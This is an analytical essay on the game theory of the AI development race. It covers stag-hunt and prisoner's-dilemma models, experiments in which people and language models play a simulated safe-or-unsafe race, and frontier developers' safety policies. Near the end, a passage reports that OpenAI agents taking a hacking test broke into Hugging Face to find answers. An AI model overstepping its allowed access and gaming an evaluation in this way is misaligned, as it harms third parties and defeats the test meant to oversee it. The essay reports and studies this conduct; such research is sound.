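C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e<sup>−0.15/σ</sup>) × (rival's chance of winning) − 1

The rival's chance of winning is calculated for the case where both states make the same choice, so it is 50% if they are equally capable. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the smallest *C* that makes a joint pause stable falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 has nearly the same effect, because who wins then depends less on cutting corners.

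Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, so a moratorium is becoming more plausible. They cite open letters from experts, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes since 2023. These are evidence of growing concern, but they don't show how governments weigh a catastrophe against winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

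### Prisoner's Dilemma or stag hunt?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives a simple condition for telling the two games apart. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated strategy for developing AGI. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, the added risk lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*.

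Each country has an equal chance of being first if they make the same choice. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left-hand side is what a country gains by improving its chance of winning. For example, suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 20%. The gain is then 0.3 × 80 = 24, and the expected payoffs are:

| Own strategy | Rival's strategy | *c* = 10 | *c* = 40 |
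|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 74 | 44 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 20 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 26 | −4 |

Accelerating is always better when *c* is 10, but when *c* is 40, a country prefers the baseline strategy if its rival also chooses it. Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium however large *c* is, because a country whose rival accelerates will suffer the harm whatever it does. A country should choose the baseline strategy only if it thinks its rival is at least 24/*c* likely to do the same, which is 60% when *c* is 40. This threshold falls as *c* rises but never reaches zero, so a country always needs some trust in its rival.

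*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post by the LessWrong user Ikaxas, argues that the race is probably a stag hunt. In its model, nothing changes if neither side builds ASI. If only one side does, it either wins or causes a catastrophe that destroys both. Building alone is worse than not building if the chance of catastrophe is greater than:

value of winning / (value of winning + cost of catastrophe)

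The break-even risk of catastrophe is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. If they also think a catastrophe would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good, they should prefer a mutual pause to building ASI alone.

The post quotes and responds to two people who doubt that restraint can last. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that being months behind could mean being behind permanently, so any agreement would be very unstable. Hunter Ash argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building AGI and using it are the same act. A country that discovers a rival's secret AGI may therefore be too late to respond. Ash thinks deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above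 50%.

Under the formula, 50% is the right figure only if winning is as good as a catastrophe is bad. Some leaders may see it that way. One commenter on the post points out that a leader who hopes ASI will cure ageing may value winning very highly.

The post also points out that the payoff for losing the race doesn't appear in the formula, so fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. But it does affect how much the two sides must trust each other. Suppose the payoff is 10 for winning and −90 for a catastrophe, which has a probability of 20%. If the payoff for losing is −10, each side needs to be at least 44% sure that the other will pause. If it is −30, each side needs to be at least 62% sure. Aschenbrenner and Ash may therefore be right that an agreement would be fragile, even if the game is a stag hunt.

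### Which facts would decide it?

Seeing developers race isn't enough to tell which game they are playing, because racing is an equilibrium in both. Grace (2026) makes a related point in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. If cities hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, their haste does not show that the horses contain treasure.

The models agree that a joint pause can be stable if the danger is large enough compared with the winner's advantage. They disagree about whether restraint can pay when the rival races:

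| Model | When joint restraint is an equilibrium | When restraint pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh | The effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β) | The firm is ahead and the effective hazard is above (1 − *g*)α |
| Roussel and colleagues, equally capable states | *C* is at least 1.6 in the example | *C* is at least 8.9 in the example |
| Abraham and colleagues | *c* is at least (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) | Never |
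| *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* | The chance of catastrophe is at least the crossover value | Never, unless catastrophe is certain |

The difference comes from what a cautious player can achieve alone. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses may still win, and if it does, its ASI will be safe. But both countries suffer the full loss in Abraham and colleagues' model if even one of them accelerates.

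**The winner's advantage** depends on how much better it is to be first and how much speed improves the chance of being first. Developers gain less from racing if the loser can soon copy the winner's technology, or if cutting corners saves little time. Some of this can be measured, such as how quickly rivals have matched earlier models. It is much harder to know in advance whether a short lead in AGI would give a country lasting military dominance.

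The perceived risk matters more than the true risk, because leaders act on what they believe. Two countries with the same information may interpret it differently. If one thinks the danger is small, it will race, and the other may then have no reason to hold back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry worse, while adding cumulative existential risks could make cooperation possible.

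**Whether restraint is observable** matters in both games. In a stag hunt, seeing others hold back reassures each country that it can safely do the same. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, countries can punish cheating only if they can detect it. Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI. Suppose *c* is 10, so a single round is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the countries get nothing until AGI arrives. If one cheats, both accelerate from the next round on. With a 10% chance of AGI in each round, the cheater has a 10% chance of getting 74 and a 90% chance of getting 50. That averages 52.4, less than the 60 it gets by continuing to cooperate. With a 50% chance of AGI in each round, cheating averages 62. Cooperation is therefore harder to sustain when AGI seems close, and it can't work if cheating goes unnoticed.

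Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how much monitoring a pause would need. Two countries face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that races secretly gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1.0 if the other finds out in time and starts racing too. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. Monitoring therefore doesn't have to be near-perfect to deter cheating, although at that level about two-thirds of any secret attempts would still succeed.

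The monitoring has to improve over time, because computing power keeps growing during the pause. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader when the agreement starts. That falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. The leader has less time to discover cheating, so monitoring becomes more expensive. After 18.9 months, it costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the price of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. But a pause lasting several years, such as the five-year one the AI Futures Project proposed, would need monitoring that gets cheaper or faster.

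*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the United States and China start by telling each other where their main AI data centres are and what their internal models can do. This would help each judge how close the other is to building dangerous systems, and prepare the way for formal inspections.

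## How do people and AI models play simulated AI races?

Two experiments from 2026 tested how people and AI models behave in a simplified AI race, instead of working out what ideal players would do. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid people to play the game online in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

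### The race game

Two players each run a company that is developing a new technology. In every round, both choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then see what the other chose. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. Each choice also earns points:

| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

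A company earns 1.4 more points by choosing Unsafe, whatever its rival does. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company with the most steps at the end gets a prize of 100 points, or each gets 50 if they tie.

The winner may suffer a setback and lose everything, including the prize. The chance of a setback is the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe. If the maximum risk is 60% and the winner chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds, the chance is 20%. Tied companies each face their own risk, but a company that loses the race faces none.

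### When is Safe an equilibrium?

Suppose each player must choose either Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round. If *p* is the maximum risk, the expected payoffs are:

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − *p*)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − *p*) |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − *p*)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − *p*) |

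Mutual Safe play is an equilibrium if 59 is at least 121.6(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be at least 0.515. Mutual Unsafe play is an equilibrium if 68(1 − *p*) is at least 5.4, which means *p* can be at most 0.921. There are therefore three cases:

- **Below 0.515, only Unsafe is an equilibrium.** Both players would do better if both chose Safe once *p* is above 0.132, so from there to 0.515 the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.
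- **From 0.515 to 0.921, both are equilibria.** The game is a stag hunt. Safe is the better choice for a player who is at least 68% sure that the rival will choose it when *p* is 0.6, or 3% sure when *p* is 0.9.
- **Above 0.921, only Safe is an equilibrium.**

Real players can change course during the race. A player who chooses Unsafe once and Safe from then on will finish half a step ahead of a rival who always chooses Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, this strategy has only a 10% chance of a setback and an expected payoff of about 99, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe. Always choosing Safe is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

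Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added two strategies that copy the rival's last choice, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With all four strategies, the players still choose Unsafe throughout in equilibrium when the maximum risk is 10% or 60%. When it is 90%, the only equilibrium is for both to start with Safe and then copy. One reason is that losing to a rival who always chooses Unsafe can be better than tying with them. A copier who starts with Safe stays half a step behind this rival and keeps about 16.6 points without any risk, whereas matching the rival from the start has an expected payoff of 6.8.

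The game comes from an earlier model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which choosing Unsafe also finishes the race sooner. When the prize is large and can be won soon, and Unsafe is 1.5 times as fast as Safe, two companies do better both choosing Unsafe than both choosing Safe if the risk is below 33%. But companies that copy whichever strategy earns more adopt Safe only if the risk is above 78%, so regulation would help them only when the risk is between 33% and 78%. The calculation leaves out any harm to the public.

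### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research, and 340 completed the experiment. Each received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5. The instructions described two companies competing for "technological supremacy", without mentioning AI.

The human figures below leave out the first round. The last column gives the predictions of an evolutionary model in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more:

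| Maximum risk | Equilibria if players never vary their choice | Unsafe choices by people | Unsafe choices in the evolutionary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Unsafe only | 64% | 99% |
| 60% | Safe or Unsafe | 56% | 98% |
| 90% | Safe or Unsafe | 56% | 2% |

The model came closer to the human results only when its players copied success very weakly and often switched strategy at random.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to affect how they played. The data supported neither prediction. After seeing these results, the researchers added the 10% condition, in which people chose Unsafe significantly more often than at 60% or 90%.

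Choosing Unsafe 56% of the time can be close to a best response even when the maximum risk is 90%. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival chooses Unsafe at random 56% of the time. A player who decides in advance how many rounds to play Unsafe does best with six, which earns about 37 points on average, compared with about 7 for none and 12 for all nine. If the maximum risk is 60%, the best number is seven. An optimiser facing this rival would therefore take slightly more risk than people did, and would play only slightly differently in the two conditions.

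The rival's last move was the clearest influence on people's choices. Suppose a player would choose Unsafe half the time after a round in which both chose Safe. With the players' positions held constant, the estimates imply these chances after other rounds:

| Previous round | Chance of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 50% |
| Only the player chose Unsafe | 45% |
| Only the rival chose Unsafe | 65% |
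| Both chose Unsafe | 69% |

Some of this may reflect lasting differences between pairs. In a second analysis, which accounted for some pairs taking more risk than others throughout, the estimated effect of the rival's last move was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind drives Unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose Safe, a player one step behind would choose Unsafe about 57% of the time if a player who was level would do so 50% of the time. This effect is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice (*p* = 0.113). But after players had chosen Unsafe themselves, those who were behind were less likely to choose it again.

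The effect of a player's position in the race is also hard to separate from the player's habits. Players fall behind only by choosing Unsafe less often than their rivals, so cautious people tend to be behind and bold people ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for effects of position only after their original predictions had failed, and they describe the results as exploratory.

### How language models played

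Pham and colleagues tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each playing against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human average of 56%. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

The models also responded differently to risk. These are the shares of Unsafe choices for people, again leaving out the first round, and for five of the models:

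| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5's choices changed the most with risk. It almost always chose Unsafe at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. This fits the equilibria for players who never vary their choice at a given risk level. But the model played only against copies of itself, so it had no difficulty coordinating on Safe.

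People played in more varied ways than any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 always followed one of two, both beginning with mutual Safe play. Naturally, 340 different people varied more than 60 records of the same model, but the models' narrow range matters to anyone who wants to use them in place of people.

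An AI model can match the human average without playing like a person. Pham and colleagues used a statistical model to predict each player's next choice from both players' last moves, the gap between them, the maximum risk and the round number. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the weight in predicting people's choices, but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. It accounted for 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, even though that model chose Unsafe much less often than people did. Even for people, the predictions scored only 54% on an accuracy measure where guessing scores 50%.

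The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model that was not one of the seven main models. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The seven main models may understand the game much better, but their choices alone don't show whether they do.

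### Races between three to five companies

Pham and colleagues also ran races with more companies, using only the two OpenAI models:

| Companies | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano | Lowest maximum risk at which mutual Safe play is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% | 0.69 |
| 4 | 27% | 87% | 0.78 |
| 5 | 22% | 84% | 0.83 |

The last column is calculated as before, assuming that players never vary their choice. Each extra company makes Safe harder to sustain, because companies that all stay Safe split the prize more ways, while one that alone chooses Unsafe still wins all of it. With three or more companies, everyone choosing Unsafe is an equilibrium at any maximum risk. Yet neither model became steadily less safe as the number of companies grew.

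The comparison is rough because adding companies also changed the points for each round. When all the companies choose Safe, each earns a third of a point per round with three companies but loses 0.2 points per round with five. There were also only ten races for each combination of model, risk and number of companies.

GPT-5-nano took more risk when its company was behind. It chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% of the time when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano's rate barely changed, from 84% to 87%.

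### Optimising, aspirations or copying?

The game has only two options, so it can't show whether players would accept a second-best reply, but it could show whether they aspire to keep up with their rivals. In the simplest form of aspiration-based learning, a player with this aspiration would repeat their last choice when level or ahead, and switch when behind. A player who fell behind after choosing Safe would therefore switch to Unsafe, and one who fell behind after choosing Unsafe would switch to Safe.

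The human results fit this prediction in both cases, and the difference between the two cases is statistically clearer (*p* = 0.011) than the effect of falling behind after mutual Safe play. But habit could explain part of the pattern, because people who usually choose Unsafe tend to be ahead and are also likely to choose Unsafe again.

An optimiser may also take more risk when behind, because the prize is worth far more than the points from each round. Even a player with no hope of catching up should choose Unsafe, because it earns 1.4 more points and only a winner can suffer a setback.

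An aspiration based on the points from each round fits the players' choices less well. A player earns the most points in a round, 2.4, by being the only one to choose Unsafe, so players who cared about these points should have repeated that choice. But they were no more likely to choose Unsafe after such a round than after one in which both chose Safe. Copying the rival explains this better, although players may have ignored the points because the prize was so much larger.

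A player may copy a rival's Unsafe choice to punish the rival, or because they expect the rival to choose Unsafe again and want to avoid losing. Fernández Domingos and Han asked participants about their reasons and expectations in a closing survey, but did not use the answers in their analysis.

A different design could separate some of these explanations. If the experimenter gave a randomly chosen player a head start, position would no longer depend only on past choices. If losers also faced the risk of a setback, an optimiser with no hope of catching up would have less reason to choose Unsafe, but someone who just hated being behind might still choose it.

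### Can these players stand in for companies?

People may cooperate less when more money is at stake. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012) studied a British game show in which two finalists each chose to split or steal a prize, often worth more than a year's average salary. Half of the 286 contestants chose to split, but they were less likely to when the prize was larger. *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* also found less cooperation at higher stakes when the same people played for several amounts. A simulated race with a £5 bonus may therefore make people look more restrained than they would be with a company's future at stake.

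Experience also affects how people play. *Professionals and students in a lobbying experiment* (Potters and van Winden, 2000) found that professional lobbyists played a lobbying game significantly differently from students. But *Testing the Waters* (Snowberg and Yariv, 2021) compared students, online workers and a representative sample of Americans, and found that behaviours were related to one another in similar ways in all three groups. How players respond to a rival's move may therefore generalise to other groups better than the exact rate at which they play Unsafe.

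Sports research gives some support to the idea that competitors take more risk when behind. *The impact of framing effects, competitive state, and time pressure* reports that expert tennis players chose the risky option 7% to 13% of the time when leading and 72% to 81% when trailing, depending on how the researchers worded the choice.

Companies also react when they fall short. *Structuring the situation* (Greve, 2023) describes more than 200 studies of firms that search for changes when profits fall below an aspiration level set by their own past results or those of their peers. These changes need not be riskier, and accidents can lead firms to improve safety. But *Unfinished business* cites studies in which firms searched less after poor results.

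Role-playing exercises involve more knowledgeable players and a wider range of actions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, in which teams play the United States, China and AI companies. At least 39 sessions included people working in or training for AI development or governance. The companies usually raced, and often put off safety work until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. In the few sessions where teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, at least one team usually broke the agreement.

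These are the impressions of three facilitators who helped design the game and filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The game's design also accounts for some of the result, because its companies race ahead unless governments act early.

Language models are a poor substitute for human players. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) found that nearly all the methods tested failed to reproduce people's choices in the 11–20 game. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared earlier models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts behaved similarly overall, but their individual actions differed significantly. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

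When Pham and colleagues changed the description of a company's executive in the AI race from the most cautious of six levels to the most risk-taking, Unsafe choices rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' own attitudes to risk had almost no relationship with how they played. The result of a race simulated with language models may therefore depend more on how the researcher describes the executives than on the incentives to race.

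## Do AI developers stop at good enough, and would it help if they did?

An AI developer that satisfices on capability is content with a model close to the most capable one available. This gives it room to slow down, which can slow the race. A developer that satisfices on safety is content once its model passes a minimum test, even if further work would make the model much safer, and this can leave the risk too high.

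If developers are content to stay near the front, the race doesn't necessarily slow down. Suppose every developer wants to be no more than three months behind the leader. They can all meet this standard at any shared speed, including full speed. The race slows only if the leader also decides that its models are good enough for now.

A safety standard that looks strict for one model can still leave a high risk for the whole industry. Suppose each model that passes the test has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and four developers each release five models a year. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or 33%. Cutting the risk to 0.5% per model would lower the yearly chance to about 10%, but developers that regard 2% as good enough have no reason to do the extra work.

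A developer that passes a minimum test and then hurries may be optimising under a constraint, which means taking the best of the options that meet a requirement, rather than satisficing overall. Suppose a regulator in the testing game makes both firms test for at least 4 weeks. Two optimisers still undercut each other until both test for exactly 4 weeks and earn 4 each. That is twice what they earn without the rule, but much less than the 11 they could earn.

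If someone relaxes the requirement, a constrained optimiser speeds up, but a developer that was satisfied with its pace has no reason to, so an observer could tell the two apart. A developer may also hold back because that is its best response, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which case it speeds up if the danger seems smaller.

### How a large prize defeats satisficing

In the testing game, a firm that tests less than its rival gains 2 and the rival loses 2. Now replace 2 with any whole number *B*. If the rival tests for 11 weeks, a firm that tests for *j* weeks less gets 11 − *j* + *B*, compared with 11 for matching the rival. Testing less is therefore strictly better whenever *j* is smaller than *B*. For prizes up to 10, this is true of exactly *B* − 1 shorter test periods, so matching the rival has rank *B*:

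| Prize *B* | Shorter test periods that pay more than 11 | Rank of testing for 11 weeks | Most a firm can gain by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

With a prize of 1, (11, 11) is a Nash equilibrium. With a prize of 10, a firm that tests for only 2 weeks gets 12, so matching the rival is the worst of the ten replies.

Two firms that each accept any of their best three replies can both keep testing for 11 weeks if the prize is 3 or less. If the prize is 4 or more, they can both test for at most 4 weeks. Even 4 weeks is possible only because there are just two shorter periods to choose from, which leaves it among each firm's best three replies.

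A fixed payoff requirement is more robust. If each firm needs 11 points, both are satisfied at (11, 11) however large the prize is, because neither compares its payoff with what it could win. This holds only if the firms don't raise their requirements when they see what a winner earns.

The calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of the prize in the AI race. It suggests that developers are less likely to settle for matching their rivals if they think the winner will take nearly everything.

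### Do developers meet the theory's conditions?

AI developers can choose from many speeds, so they can settle for one that is good enough. In 2026 OpenAI paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little more than two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Developers can also delay releasing a finished model.

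It is less clear that all developers can be satisfied at once. Several can be close to the front, but only one can be first, and even a developer that cares about safety may want to lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract staff and customers, so rivals copy those practices. He adds that this works better for the leading company, although being ahead also speeds up the field. If every developer wants to lead for this reason, they are like Dixon's firms that aspire to more than they can all earn, and cooperation won't spread.

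To learn from dissatisfaction, developers also need failures they can survive. One such failure came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* explains that the agents were taking a test of hacking skills and believed they would find some of the answers there. The incident helped persuade Amodei to call for a slower pace.

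However, firms in the learning models often need many rounds to find a better outcome, and a much worse incident might leave AI developers with too few. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei warned that more powerful agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months. A developer may also learn too little from harm to somebody else. An aspiration learner changes course only when its own payoff falls below its aspiration, and in this case the victim was another company.

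Aspiration learners don't need to see what their rivals do, but developers that hold back only if their rivals do need a way to check that they are. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the problem with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. From outside, a data centre training a new AI model looks the same as one answering users' questions.

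Inspectors inside the companies could help. Anthropic let the nonprofit METR review its internal data and interview its staff, and METR estimated that the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

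### What counts as safe enough?

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules that link dangerous abilities to safeguards, so each company says in advance what it would regard as safe enough.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's list of changes (2026) describes the thresholds it added in 2025. One was the ability to give substantial help to a moderately well-funded state programme for developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two others were the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work and the ability to dramatically accelerate progress in AI research.

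A minimum test is useful only if the developer can tell whether a model has reached the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not fully automate entry-level AI research. But it said that ruling out this capability was getting harder, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its promise to stop training a model that reached a threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. It now publishes safety goals and regular reports arguing that its models are safe. For example, its *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the expected harm from known misalignment, meaning AI behaviour its developers did not intend, is low.

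In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi describes the new version of the policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. Major advances still need approval from senior executives, the board and the trust that oversees Anthropic's mission, but no fixed test requires them to refuse.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model and while it develops a Critical one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post, argues that this commitment is weak. It notes that only the cybersecurity thresholds trigger safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond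 to Critical capabilities. In May, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

These rules are closer to optimising under a constraint than to satisficing on capability. Neither company has said that some level of capability is enough. Each plans to keep improving its models as long as it can meet its own safety standard.

Anthropic's safety goals are closer to satisficing. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, and removed it from the list. Whether this kind of satisficing is harmful depends on what the company does after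 meeting a goal. Earlier, in April, Anthropic had replaced another completed goal, to launch ambitious research projects, with more detailed goals for those projects, which resembles an aspiration level that rises after success.

### What if a rival goes ahead?

Both companies can relax their standards because of what rivals do. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic will not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor has already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Purnell reports in *Anthropic adds caveat to AI safety policy in race against rivals* that the company will also not delay development if it believes it lacks a significant lead.

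PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

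The testing game shows how much the wording of such exceptions can matter. Suppose a firm promises to test for at least 9 weeks, with or without an exception for a rival that tests less. The prize is 2 again, each firm can tell how long the other tests, and each does as well as it can while keeping any promise it has made:

| Promise | Who makes it | Weeks in equilibrium | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
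| None | – | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| At least 9 weeks, whatever the rival does | One firm (listed first) | 9, 8 | 6, 10 |
| At least 9 weeks, whatever the rival does | Both | 9, 9 | 9, 9 |
| At least 9 weeks, or as many as the rival if that is fewer | One firm | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| At least 9 weeks, or as many as the rival if that is fewer | Both | Any equal pair from 2, 2 to 9, 9 | From 2, 2 to 9, 9 |
| At least 9 weeks, or one week more than the rival if that is fewer | One firm (listed first) | Any pair one week apart, from 3, 2 to 9, 8 | From 0, 4 to 6, 10 |
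| At least 9 weeks, or one week more than the rival if that is fewer | Both | 9, 9 | 9, 9 |

If only one firm makes the promise and it is allowed to match its rival, the promise achieves nothing. The rival cuts testing to 8 weeks, the firm follows, the rival cuts to 7, and so on until both reach 2. If both firms make the promise, neither may undercut the other, so they can both test for 9 weeks. But they can also get stuck at any lower number, because each is allowed to match a rival that tests less.

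OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's is like promising to test for one week longer than the rival. If both firms promise this, they can't both test for less than 9 weeks, since each would have to test for longer than the other. But safeguards are much harder to compare than weeks of testing, so two companies could each sincerely believe that their own were better.

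A promise without exceptions raises the lone firm's payoff from 2 to 6, even though the rival wins the prize. The promise benefits the firm that makes it only if the prize is below 6. With a prize of 10, the firm would get −2. This may be why a company that expects a large prize wants an exception. Whatever the prize, though, the promise raises the two firms' combined payoff from 4 to 16, even when it leaves the firm that makes it worse off. Anthropic's claim that pausing alone could make the world less safe therefore needs a further assumption, for example that the company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others.

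Anthropic's "significant lead" test could be a form of satisficing on capability, in which the company slows down once it is far enough ahead. But at most one developer can be significantly ahead of all the others, and Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a close race, the test would give no developer a reason to delay.

### The calls to pace the frontier

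In 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for the ability to slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Then, on September 12, Amodei called for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and several of his rivals soon endorsed the call. He believed even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

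Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with China and other authoritarian states.

Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, and said companies did not need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law to begin.

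The companies' calls for restraint don't fit satisficing on capability, because a developer content to be near the front could slow down without asking its rivals to do the same. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes the companies as in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But if assurance would be enough, the game is a stag hunt, because in a one-off prisoner's dilemma a company would gain by racing even if it were sure its rival would slow down.

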